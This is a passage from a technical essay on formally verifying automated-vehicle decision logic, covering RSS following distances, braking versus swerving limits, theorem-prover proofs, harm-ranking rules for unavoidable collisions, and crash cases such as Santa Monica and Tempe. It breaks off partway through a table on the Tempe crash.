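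The 58 metres are enough if the lead car brakes, but not if it swerves away at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. With the same values, stopping behind a stationary car takes 115 metres. The Highway Pilot planner crashed in a similar way: it had not considered a car behind the lead car, and hit it. RSS covers hidden vehicles in a separate rule about limited visibility.

### When the road is worse than the formula assumes

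If the ego vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, the safe distance rises from 58 to 83 metres. The proof remains correct, but it no longer applies to a car that has kept 58 metres. The next table shows what happens to such a car when one assumption is false and the others hold.

| What differs from the assumptions | Gap the car needed | Speed at which it hits the lead car |
|---|---|---|
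| Own braking is 4 m/s², not 5 | 83 m | 51 km/h |
| Response time is 1 s, not 0.5 s | 84 m | 58 km/h |
| Lead car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 70 m | 38 km/h |
| Lead car stops instantly | 115 m | 85 km/h |

A wet road usually reduces the lead car's braking too. If both cars lose a fifth of their braking, the ego vehicle needs 69 metres. It needs 83 metres if only its own braking is reduced, for instance because its tyres are more worn or its load is heavier than the engineers assumed.

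Engineers could protect the guarantee by choosing very cautious values, but these can prevent traffic from flowing normally. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, a car that assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake has to treat that car as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about others, and they suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow. A car has to detect ice before it can use the value for ice, so premise 4 partly depends on premise 5.

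### The last point for braking and the last point for steering

When a car is too close to stop, it may still be able to steer around the obstacle. In a simplified calculation, stopping from a speed of v metres per second by braking at 8 m/s² takes v²/16 metres. Suppose the car must move two metres sideways to clear the obstacle. It accelerates sideways at 5 m/s² over the first metre and decelerates sideways at the same rate over the second, so that it is heading straight again as it reaches the obstacle. This takes 1.26 seconds at any forward speed.

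| Speed | Last point for braking | Last point for steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 11 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 18 m |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 35 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 46 m |

These figures assume a dry road, a stationary obstacle, free space beside it, no response time and no loss of forward speed during the swerve. They are optimistic because a real car needs time to build up sideways acceleration. It also cannot brake and steer at full strength together, since both use the same tyre grip.

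Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to steer around an obstacle grows only in proportion to it. Above about 73 km/h, a vehicle that is too close to an obstacle to stop may therefore still be able to steer around it. Decision logic that brakes while it can and swerves only as a last resort suits a motorway, but at 50 km/h braking should be the last resort, because it still works between 18 and 12 metres from the obstacle and steering does not. On a road with half the grip, the threshold falls to about 52 km/h, so the right choice also depends on the surface.

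At 100 km/h, a car between 48 and 35 metres from the obstacle can avoid it only by steering, and it crosses that stretch in 0.47 seconds. The earlier rule that the car must swerve within t seconds when it cannot stop would therefore need a t of at most 0.47. If a planner takes half a second to decide, a collision can become unavoidable before it finishes.

The margin is even smaller in the earlier example of a person ten metres in front of a car at 50 km/h. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.2 metres sideways to miss a person in front of its centre. Accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², it moves 1.3 metres by the time it reaches the person, provided it does not start to straighten up before then. If it starts a tenth of a second late, it moves less than a metre and hits the person, even though the next lane is empty.

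*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compared evasive steering with braking in 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, the time to collision and the road's friction. The steering strategies avoided 81% of collisions, and the average impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. At this junction, steering through was about as difficult as stopping, much as in the table near 73 km/h, where the last points for the two manoeuvres lie close together.

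Arab and colleagues provide evidence from tests. They describe the car's response as a state machine in which an evasive manoeuvre either succeeds or, after a timeout or an error, the car tries to limit the damage instead. They use this state machine to generate test scenarios that trigger each transition. They report covering 100% of the parameter space in 1,880 runs, but that many runs cannot include every combination of speed, time and friction, so the figure can only refer to a finite set of cases. They also assume that perception detects the hazard. They present their framework as a response to what they see as the inherent limits of complete formality in complex real situations.

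### Proofs about continuous motion

A proof can cover all the speeds and distances between the tested ones. Differential dynamic logic, a language for such proofs, describes a car as a hybrid program, in which software instructions alternate with stretches of physical motion. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used it in *Slow Down, Move Over* to prove the RSS following distance correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A theorem prover checks a chain of logical steps, some of which a human usually supplies, instead of exploring states one after another. The result holds for every permitted value of the symbols.

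A car that approaches a stationary obstacle gives a simple example. The car is at position x and the obstacle is at c. At least once every ρ seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration a, using this program:

| Part of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `?(c − x ≥ vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/2b); a := A` | if the car could accelerate for a whole cycle and still stop in time, it may accelerate |
| `∪ a := −b` | or it may brake |
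| `∪ (?v = 0; a := 0)` | or, if it has stopped, it may stay where it is |
| `t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ρ}` | then it moves for at most ρ seconds, without reversing |
| `( … )*` | all of this repeats any number of times |

The notation x′ = v means that the position changes at the rate v. The property to prove is

x + v²/2b ≤ c → [program] x ≤ c

Square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the formula means that a car that starts with enough room to stop never passes the obstacle. Angle brackets, as in ⟨program⟩, would mean "after at least one run".

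The proof needs an inductive invariant, like the ones nuXmv looks for in an unbounded search. The property itself, x ≤ c, is again too weak. The right invariant is x + v²/(2b) ≤ c, where the left side is the point at which the car would stop if it started braking now.

This invariant is true at the start, and it implies x ≤ c because v²/2b is never negative. It also remains true through each cycle. While the car brakes, its position advances at the rate v and its remaining braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so the stopping point doesn't move. A stationary car's stopping point is its current position, which doesn't change either. The car may accelerate only if the test in the first row has confirmed that the stopping point will still be short of the obstacle at the end of the cycle.

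For two cars, Strauss and Mitsch use an invariant that compares two stopping points:

x₁ + v₁²/2b ≤ x₂ + v₂²/2B

The paper also requires that the ego vehicle is not ahead of the lead car. It prints v₁ on both sides, evidently a misprint. As printed, the invariant would hold for a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 34 metres behind a stationary car, although the vehicle needs 90 metres to stop.

Strauss and Mitsch proved that a car which keeps the RSS distance and makes the proper response never hits the car ahead, and that with any smaller gap a collision is possible. The 58 metres in the example are therefore the minimum safe distance under those assumptions. Strauss and Mitsch proved the same two results for cars that meet head-on in one lane, where both have to brake. At 50 km/h each, with the same response time, acceleration and braking, the two cars need 62 metres between them.

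Motion in these proofs is continuous, so no car can jump through another, as one could between the Highway Pilot model's one-second steps. Strauss and Mitsch also showed how to narrow the proved model to a controller with one definite action in each situation and translate that controller into Python, and they proved that both steps preserve safety. This supports premise 1, except that the translation proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

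However, the model of motion is simple. It leaves out tyre friction, which would have led to equations whose solutions have no exact formula and made the proof much harder. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion for later work, so their result covers braking but not swerving. They cite a 2020 proof about swerving manoeuvres by Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin.

### How a faulty controller can pass

KeYmaera X can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but not that the model is sensible. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows two ways a faulty controller can be proved safe.

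Their example is a safety controller that has to stop a car before stationary obstacles. When another component requests an acceleration, the safety controller passes the request on if c − x ≥ vρ + ½Aρ² and otherwise brakes. Unlike the test in the earlier program, this one omits the braking distance at the end. The controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle during the current cycle, not whether the car can still stop afterwards.

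Suppose the car is standing one metre from the obstacle, each cycle lasts one second, the maximum acceleration A is 2 m/s² and the braking rate b is 3 m/s². The other component requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². Even at 2 m/s², the car would move exactly one metre in one cycle, so the controller allows the request. A second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop, but only 0.1 metres remain. To avoid the obstacle, it would have to brake at 16 m/s², about twice what a car can manage on a dry road.

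KeYmaera X nevertheless accepted a proof that this controller is safe. The environment model chooses the obstacle's position again in every cycle, and only from positions where the car can still stop. On its own, this restriction is as reasonable as the similar limit on other cars in the Highway Pilot model. But after the controller makes its mistake, the car can no longer stop before reaching the obstacle's old position, so that position is not permitted. The model therefore moves the obstacle at least 0.44 metres further away, and the car never hits it.

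The proof used the weak invariant x ≤ c. Selvaraj and colleagues rule out this error by requiring that, in every state satisfying the invariant, the environment model allows the obstacle to stay where it is. The weak invariant fails this condition. The stronger invariant x + v²/2b ≤ c meets it, and the faulty controller cannot be verified with that invariant. In the Highway Pilot model, nuXmv found crashes, so the limit did not keep every bad decision from causing one.

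The other error is to assume so much about the rest of the car that it is safe whatever the safety controller does. In a second version of the example, the component that requests accelerations never requests one that would take the car beyond its braking distance within a cycle, so the same faulty controller passes again. The model also passes a check that engineers sometimes use, which is that at least one run reaches a safe state. A better check is to delete the controller from the model and attempt the proof again, much like removing `brakes` from the taxi's first plan. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof did not show that the controller works.

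### Pulling over in stages

A minimal risk manoeuvre may involve several lane changes and a stop at a particular place. The car must keep safe distances, but it might do so and still never reach the hard shoulder. Hasuo and colleagues therefore developed goal-aware RSS, whose rules guarantee that the car both avoids collisions and reaches its goal.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) sets out the notation. Each rule has the form [P] α [Q] : S. If P is true when the car starts the manoeuvre α, then the manoeuvre ends, Q is true at that point, and S is true throughout. For a lane change, Q might be "the car is in lane 2" and S "the car keeps its safe distances". Ordinary RSS has the same form without the goal Q.

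*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that if one manoeuvre leads from A to B and another leads from B to C, performing them in turn leads from A to C. Engineers can therefore prove each stage separately. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that must pull over and stop at a set point on the shoulder, with sub-goals that include reaching lane 2 and then lane 3. The engineers start with the final stop and work backwards, deriving what must be true before each stage. They also work out how long the car should cruise, brake or accelerate in each stage.

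An example shows why they work backwards. Suppose the stopping point is 200 metres ahead, lane 3 is the shoulder, each lane change takes four seconds, and the car brakes at 4 m/s².

| Stage, starting from the end | Latest start at 20 m/s | Latest start at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the shoulder | 50 m before the stopping point | 28 m |
| Change from lane 2 to lane 3 | 130 m | 88 m |
| Change from lane 1 to lane 2 | 210 m | 148 m |

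At 20 m/s the car has ten metres less than it needs to complete the manoeuvre. If it first brakes to 15 m/s, which takes 22 metres, it needs 170 metres in total and can still stop in the right place. A planner that checked only the first lane change might find a free gap, move the car over at 20 m/s and detect only on the shoulder that the car could not stop in the right place.

Slowing down increases the gap the ego vehicle needs in the other lanes. If a car in lane 2 is approaching from behind at 25 m/s, the RSS formula with the earlier values requires a gap of 58 metres behind an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, and 69 metres at 15 m/s. The condition for starting the whole manoeuvre therefore has to combine the distance to the stopping point with the gaps in every lane.

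If a planner chooses "pull over" only when this combined condition is true, there is a proof that it can finish the manoeuvre, as long as the other cars behave as RSS assumes. If the condition is false, the planner must choose another stopping point or a different manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane, which needs its own rule. Because every scenario needs its own rule, the researchers consider it impractical to derive the rules with pen and paper on a large scale.

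### Checking decisions and clocks separately

AJPF, the checker that runs the agent program itself, cannot handle time, so it cannot verify deadlines alone. *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) combines it with Uppaal, which can handle time. In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically and communicate by radio. Each vehicle has a Gwendolen agent that decides when to join or leave.

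To join a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells a vehicle in the platoon to open a space. When the space is ready, the leader agrees and the joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. The agent then switches on automatic speed control and, once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering. Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to prove properties such as "if the vehicle never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts the lane change".

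Uppaal works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A transition may depend on a clock. For example, the model leaves the state "changing lane" between 15 and 25 seconds after entering it. Opening a space, closing a space and approaching the vehicle in front each take 5 to 15 seconds. Uppaal checked a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles in under three seconds. It confirmed that a vehicle receives permission to join only after the space is open, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

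The printed figures are slightly inconsistent. Joining involves opening a space, changing lane, approaching the vehicle in front and closing the space, which take 30 to 70 seconds in total. Leaving involves opening a space and changing lane, which take 20 to 40 seconds in total, but the verified bounds are 30 and 50 seconds. Both pairs of bounds would be exactly right if each change of spacing took 15 to 25 seconds, so the model may have contained that figure or some other delay.

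Kamali and colleagues combine the results from the two tools with a theorem. For AJPF, they remove all time limits from the models of the vehicle and the radio. The agent then faces every sequence of events that the timed models allow, and more, so any property proved in AJPF also holds with the time limits in place. For Uppaal, they keep the clocks and reduce each agent to its inputs and outputs. They assume that the agent's reasoning takes no time, so leaving it out does not affect any deadline. If each agent passes in AJPF and the whole platoon passes in Uppaal, the complete system satisfies both sets of properties.

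The theorem covers only properties that keep beliefs and deadlines apart. "Within half a second of believing that there is an obstacle, the agent brakes" combines the two. An engineer would have to restate it by replacing the belief with the signal that causes it, since the signal can appear in the Uppaal model. The assumption that reasoning takes no time is harmless when a manoeuvre lasts a minute, but it matters in an emergency stop because a Gwendolen agent needs a separate reasoning cycle for each item of a plan.

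AJPF produced a 1,396-state model of the agent, which an algorithm reduced to 34 states. The researchers then built the 29-state Uppaal version by hand. An error in this step could make the timing result apply to a slightly different agent from the one AJPF modelled.

Slow verification limited what the researchers could check. The agent checks took around 20 minutes, down from about 12 hours in the first version of the study, which Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) published under the same title. To keep the checks feasible, the researchers supplied only inputs that the vehicle and radio could plausibly produce. At first, their environment model reported success whenever the agent requested a lane change, which concealed that the agent had no plans for a failed one. AJPF could not reveal this omission, and the researchers found it in simulation.

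The most urgent decisions in a platoon are outside the proof. According to the 2016 version, vehicles normally travel about five metres apart. At 25 m/s, a following vehicle covers that distance in 0.2 seconds, so if it brakes as hard as the vehicle in front but starts 0.2 seconds later, the gap will have closed by the time both stop. Vehicles this close together depend on a fast and reliable radio link, which Kamali and colleagues assume. They intended the agent to keep the platoon safe during short radio delays and dissolve it during long ones, but the verified program contains neither procedure. When both were included, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

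## When no manoeuvre avoids the collision

Engineers can prove that a car always starts to brake or steer while it still has room to avoid a collision, but some hazards first appear when it is already too close. If a child runs out from behind a van two metres ahead, the property □¬collision may fail whatever the decision logic does. Engineers then need another property to define which of the remaining choices is acceptable. Premise 2, that the property captures safe behaviour, is hardest to defend here, because people disagree about what the car should do.

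### What makes a collision unavoidable

A collision is unavoidable from a state s if every manoeuvre open to the ego vehicle in that state leads to contact:

U(s) ⇔ for every manoeuvre m in M(s), the run that follows m reaches contact

M(s) contains the manoeuvres the vehicle can physically carry out, given its speed, tyre grip and the time its system needs to respond. The definition uses other road users' actual movements. If it covered every movement they might make, almost every moment in dense traffic would count as a state in which a collision is unavoidable. Robotics researchers have studied such states as "inevitable collision states". *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which cites that research, predicts that even sophisticated automated vehicles will still crash.

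To classify a real crash, an investigator can work backwards from the impact to the last state in which some manoeuvre would still have prevented it. If the car's sensors could already detect the hazard at that point, the collision was avoidable and the planner failed to avoid it. If the hazard was still hidden, no reaction could have helped, but a slower approach might have. In a few crashes a slower approach would not have helped either, for instance when a lorry with failed brakes runs into a car waiting at a red light.

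The Highway Pilot model excluded unavoidable collisions caused by other drivers, so its checks give no guidance on them. A collision in California shows how hard such collisions are to classify.

### A child behind a tall vehicle

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the tall SUV in front, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in daylight, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

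NTSB does not give an impact speed. Waymo puts it at under 6 mph in a statement included in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Waymo also claims that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* reproduces a further passage, in which the company says the car detected her "immediately" as she began to emerge.

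The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In that document, the agency asks the broader question of whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. The investigation covers the car's intended behaviour in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits. By early September, NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

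The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. This is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. The car had just turned out of a junction and may still have been accelerating. A gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in the nine metres or so before it braked.

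### Braking at once or approaching more slowly

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of whether a slower car would have avoided the collision. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking equally hard at the same point from less than √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl.

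Assuming it braked at 8 m/s², the rate used earlier for a dry road, the Waymo car had braked for 3.2 metres when it hit the girl and needed another 0.45 metres to stop. It would have stopped in time if it had braked 0.06 seconds sooner. By the same calculation, the human driver in the claim, who hits the girl at 14 mph, starts braking about 0.26 seconds later than the Waymo car did. The next table varies the approach speed and keeps the distance the same.

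| Approach speed | Impact speed with Waymo's reported braking | Impact speed if braking starts 0.26 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | no contact | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | no contact | 6 mph |
| 11 mph | no contact | no contact |

On these figures, a human approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl no harder than the Waymo car did after approaching at 17 mph. In Waymo's comparison, both drivers approach at the same speed, so it measures the benefit of quick braking. It doesn't address whether a careful human would have driven past that queue at 17 mph, which is closer to what NHTSA is asking.

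Once the car had started to brake, braking probably could not have prevented the collision, but a slightly slower approach probably could have. Both conclusions rely on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and treat the girl's position as fixed. She was in fact running from the car's left to its right, and the damage near the right headlight suggests she had almost cleared its path. The published accounts do not show whether the car had room to steer.

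If Waymo's account is right, a property that requires prompt braking, □(person_emerges ⇒ ◇≤t full_braking), would have held in Santa Monica for any reasonable t. So would a property that limits the car to 25 mph at the point of impact. Both are worth proving, since quick braking may have kept the injuries minor. But a car can satisfy both and still hit a child it could have avoided by driving slightly slower.

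The missing property limits speed near blocked views:

□(blocked_view ⇒ v ≤ 2b(y/w − ρ))

Here y is the sideways gap between the parked vehicles and the car's path, w is the speed at which a hidden child might run, ρ is the car's response time and b is its braking rate. The child enters the car's path y/w seconds after she appears. If the car reaches her crossing point before then, it passes in front of her. Otherwise it has to stop within the distance it would have covered in that time, so vρ + v²/2b ≤ vy/w. Dividing by v gives the limit.

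With a child running at 3 m/s, a response time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is about 17 mph for a gap of two metres, 11 mph for one and a half metres and 5 mph for one metre. Moving half a metre away from a row of parked cars thus allows the car to drive 6 mph faster or more. (The formula ignores the car's length, so the child might still run into its side.)

The rule would make cars drive very slowly along every narrow street with parked vehicles. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that children run more slowly or by applying the rule only near schools at certain times, but the car will then drive too fast to stop for some children. A model checker can show that the car keeps to the limit, but regulators and the public have to decide which risk to accept.

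### Four rules for when contact is certain

Slower driving reduces the number of unavoidable collisions but does not eliminate them. Philosophers often use the trolley problem to discuss the choice between unavoidable harms. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that people disagree about the correct answer to many such problems, which makes it hard to say what a verifier should prove.

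According to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), engineers tend either to give the vehicle fixed rules or to have it maximise some benefit. Computers can do both easily, but the paper describes shortcomings in each. The four rules below are also easy for computers to follow but have shortcomings.

The 2017 grid taxi chose to hit whichever obstacle would damage the vehicle least. Engineers can estimate damage from crash tests, and when the obstacles are all inanimate, this rule usually protects the passengers too. It fails badly when people are among the obstacles, because hitting a pedestrian damages a car less than hitting a concrete wall. A car choosing between the two would steer towards the pedestrian.

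**Least expected harm to people.** For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the probability of each injury by its severity and adds the results, then picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. This rule addresses what matters most in a crash, but the car must make several uncertain estimates within a fraction of a second. Minimising the total can also be unfair. If the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, the one with a helmet will probably suffer less, so the rule directs the car at the person who took more care.

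Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving addressed unavoidable collisions in 20 rules published in June 2017. The rules put human life above animals and property. When a collision is unavoidable, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and they forbid offsetting victims against one another. A car may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but held that nobody can standardise genuine choices between one life and another in advance.

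Engineers can express the ban on personal distinctions as a property that requires the decision logic to choose the same manoeuvre in any two situations that differ only in somebody's age or sex. A model checker can test this by running two copies of the logic side by side. But a car that ignores age might still estimate injuries from a person's height. Children are shorter than adults, so the decision could depend indirectly on age.

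A rule that the car must never leave its lane keeps it predictable and stops it from moving the danger onto somebody in the next lane or on the pavement. The rule is also a simple invariant to check. Its main weakness is that it makes some collisions unavoidable by removing every evasive swerve from M(s).

Some people argue that a car should always make an emergency stop in a straight line instead of trying to solve a trolley problem. Braking reduces the force of a crash whatever the car hits. If the car doesn't steer, all of its tyres' grip is available for braking, and it doesn't need to work out who is standing where. Other road users also expect a car to brake this way.

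One can argue ethically for braking without ranking harms. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers a driver with a pedestrian in front and another car behind. The driver can rationally believe that the car behind may stop in time, so braking is compatible with the plans of the person in it. Some of the pedestrian's plans require the driver to stop, so failing to brake is incompatible with those plans.

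Straight-line braking is a poor rule to apply in every emergency, since a fast car can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too close to stop. If engineers limit the rule to unavoidable collisions, the decision logic has to identify them, and an error could make the car brake into somebody it could have steered around. Even when a collision is certain, the rule may direct the car at a child when it could have hit a hedge instead. The rule is still a sensible default when the car has little information about its surroundings, because it requires few estimates.

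### Proving that an agent follows its ranking

If a manufacturer ranks harms, a model checker can determine whether the decision logic follows the ranking. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) showed this for an agent program that selects the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The program controls an unmanned aircraft, but the same method could apply to a car.

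An ethical policy in this system is a list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. Dennis and Fisher recount that harming people ranked worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. In one scenario the aircraft must make an emergency landing, and the available sites may include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

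*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, is a forerunner of this work and explains the mechanism in more detail. When the agent has no ordinary plan left, it requests new ones from an external planner, which labels each plan with the principles it may violate. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations.

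In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. The paper numbers the dangers, with a higher number meaning a more serious violation, but its text and its printed program rank them in opposite orders.

| Route | What it puts at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the printed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | own aircraft, a person | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
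| Continue | an aircraft with people on board | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the text, the agent turns left, as the paper reports. With the ranks in the listing, it would continue towards the other aircraft. The listing is probably a misprint, but if it were the real policy, a proof that the agent follows its policy would still succeed.

For another scenario, with an intruding aircraft, the researchers proved that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. As Fisher and Dennis point out in *Verifiable Autonomy*, such checks of agent programs cover what the system chooses given its beliefs, not its effect on the world.

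In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) objects that the 2016 method assumes a single context, foreseen by the designer, and only one applicable plan. The objection about context is reasonable, since the method assumes that the designer knows all the contexts in advance. The objection about plans seems mistaken, because the method is meant to compare several plans.

Engineers can look for mistakes in the ranking itself by checking scenarios where the right answer is clear. Dennis and Fisher did this with a smart home that had to evacuate people during a fire at night. Its ethical rule forbade using any bad consequence as a means to a good one. The designers had scored the electricity used by turning on the lights as −1 and getting everyone to safety as +10. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the rule prohibited the evacuation. A car with the same rule might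 not cross a solid line to save a pedestrian, because crossing the line is a minor harm and the means of saving her.

A measure can also fail by rating all the options equal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) shows how to model check the obligations of an autonomous vehicle by assigning a value to each possible run. In one example, the value is the shortest time to collision along the run, and a higher value is better. If every run ends in contact, the shortest time is zero in all of them, so the measure rates an impact at 6 mph the same as one at 17 mph.

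Like a ranking of traffic rules, a ranking of harms doesn't account for how the emergency arose. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) examined a robot that tries to stop two simulated humans from falling into a hole. The robot predicts the outcome of each action and gives a human's fall a score of 10 and a collision a score of 4. The checker tried four actions with every combination of four outcomes, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. It proved that the robot selects an action for which it predicts a human will fall only if it predicts the same for every other action.

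In a simulation on a small grid, one of the humans nevertheless fell about 72% of the time. Before the robot could detect that anyone was in danger, it moved to the far corner, which was the nearest safe point to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to that human. The robot looked only one action ahead, so the ranking could not penalise this move. A harm ranking in the Santa Monica car would have had the same weakness if it took effect only when the girl appeared, because the car had already chosen its speed by then.

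### How a small error reverses the choice

A correct proof and a reasonable ranking still depend on the harm estimates. Suppose a car cannot stop in time to avoid a stationary car in its lane with one person inside. It can brake in a straight line and hit that car, or swerve onto a verge where a pedestrian is standing. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting the person or their car | Chance of serious injury if it does | Expected serious injuries |
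|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 100% | 10% | 0.100 |
| Swerve, as the car estimates | 20% | 45% | 0.090 |
| Swerve, in reality | 25% | 45% | 0.113 |

The verified property is that the car always chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest estimated harm:

□(chosen(m) ⇒ for every available m′, Ĥ(m) ≤ Ĥ(m′))

Ĥ is the estimated harm. The car swerves because 0.090 is less than 0.100, and the property holds. Given the true chance of hitting the pedestrian, the same decision logic would have made the car brake in its lane. An error of five percentage points reversed the choice, and the proof cannot reveal the error because the true harm does not appear in the formula. Even if the estimate were correct, the German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would arguably prohibit the swerve.

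Coarser rankings avoid some of these reversals. In the unmanned aircraft's policy, both manoeuvres would violate "do not harm people", whatever the percentages. But such a policy treats a 1% risk of hitting somebody the same as a certainty. Small errors also still matter when the planner decides whether to label a plan. If it ignores risks below 1% and estimates a 2% risk as 0.5%, the plan appears harmless and ranks above every labelled plan. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, list the labelling of severity and uncertainty among the unsolved problems.

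Engineers can allow for errors by making straight-line braking the default and permitting another manoeuvre only when it is clearly less harmful. If each estimate is wrong by at most e, a swerve is certain to be less harmful when Ĥ(swerve) + 2e < Ĥ(brake). In the example, the estimates differ by 0.01, so the car may swerve only if each is wrong by less than half a percentage point.

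## When the vehicle's beliefs are wrong

The swerving car in the last example misjudged a probability by five percentage points. A car can also be wrong about simpler facts, such as whether anything is in its lane. Most proofs about decision logic assume premise 5, that the car's beliefs are true, without proving it.

### "If it believes X, it does Y"

Most properties of agent programs have this form, in which B again marks a belief and A an action:

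□(B hazard ⇒ ◇≤t A response)

This is a conditional guarantee. Whenever the agent believes there is a hazard, it responds within t seconds. The formula has no term for the hazard itself, so a correct rule can still produce a dangerous act:

1. Rule: if an object blocks the lane and the agent believes the left lane is empty, it moves left.
2. Belief: the left lane is empty.
3. Fact: a motorcyclist is in the left lane.

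The agent moves left and hits the motorcyclist. It followed its rule, so a model checker would find no violation in this run.

A passenger wants the guarantee □(hazard ⇒ ◇≤T A response), which depends on the hazard itself rather than the car's belief about it. To derive it from the conditional guarantee, engineers need a second formula, □(hazard ⇒ ◇≤d B hazard), which requires the car to notice every hazard within d seconds. The deadlines add, so T = d + t. In the earlier example of a concrete block 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, braking had to start within 1.3 seconds. If the decision logic takes 0.3 seconds of that, the sensing software has one second to detect the block.

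The motorcyclist example needs a formula in the other direction, □(B lane_empty ⇒ lane_empty), because the agent acted on a false all-clear. Engineers also have to limit false alarms, because software that always reported an obstacle in every lane would never miss a hazard or give a false all-clear, but the car would never move.

All of these formulas concern perception, and a model checker cannot easily test them. It would need an exact definition of what a motorcyclist looks like to a camera, which nobody has. Engineers therefore usually estimate how often perception fails instead of proving that it doesn't.

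A conditional guarantee is still useful because it rules out one cause of a crash. If the rule is proven and the log shows that the car believed the lane was empty, investigators can concentrate on perception. The cases below come from accident and recall reports, not verification studies. In each case, the car's logic could have satisfied the properties described while the car acted dangerously, but nothing suggests that anyone had proved them.

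### Tempe: an object that kept changing class

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. Unlike the girl in Santa Monica, who ran out from behind a tall vehicle, the woman was in the sensors' view for 5.6 seconds. The NTSB reconstructed how the system classified her.

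| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
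| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

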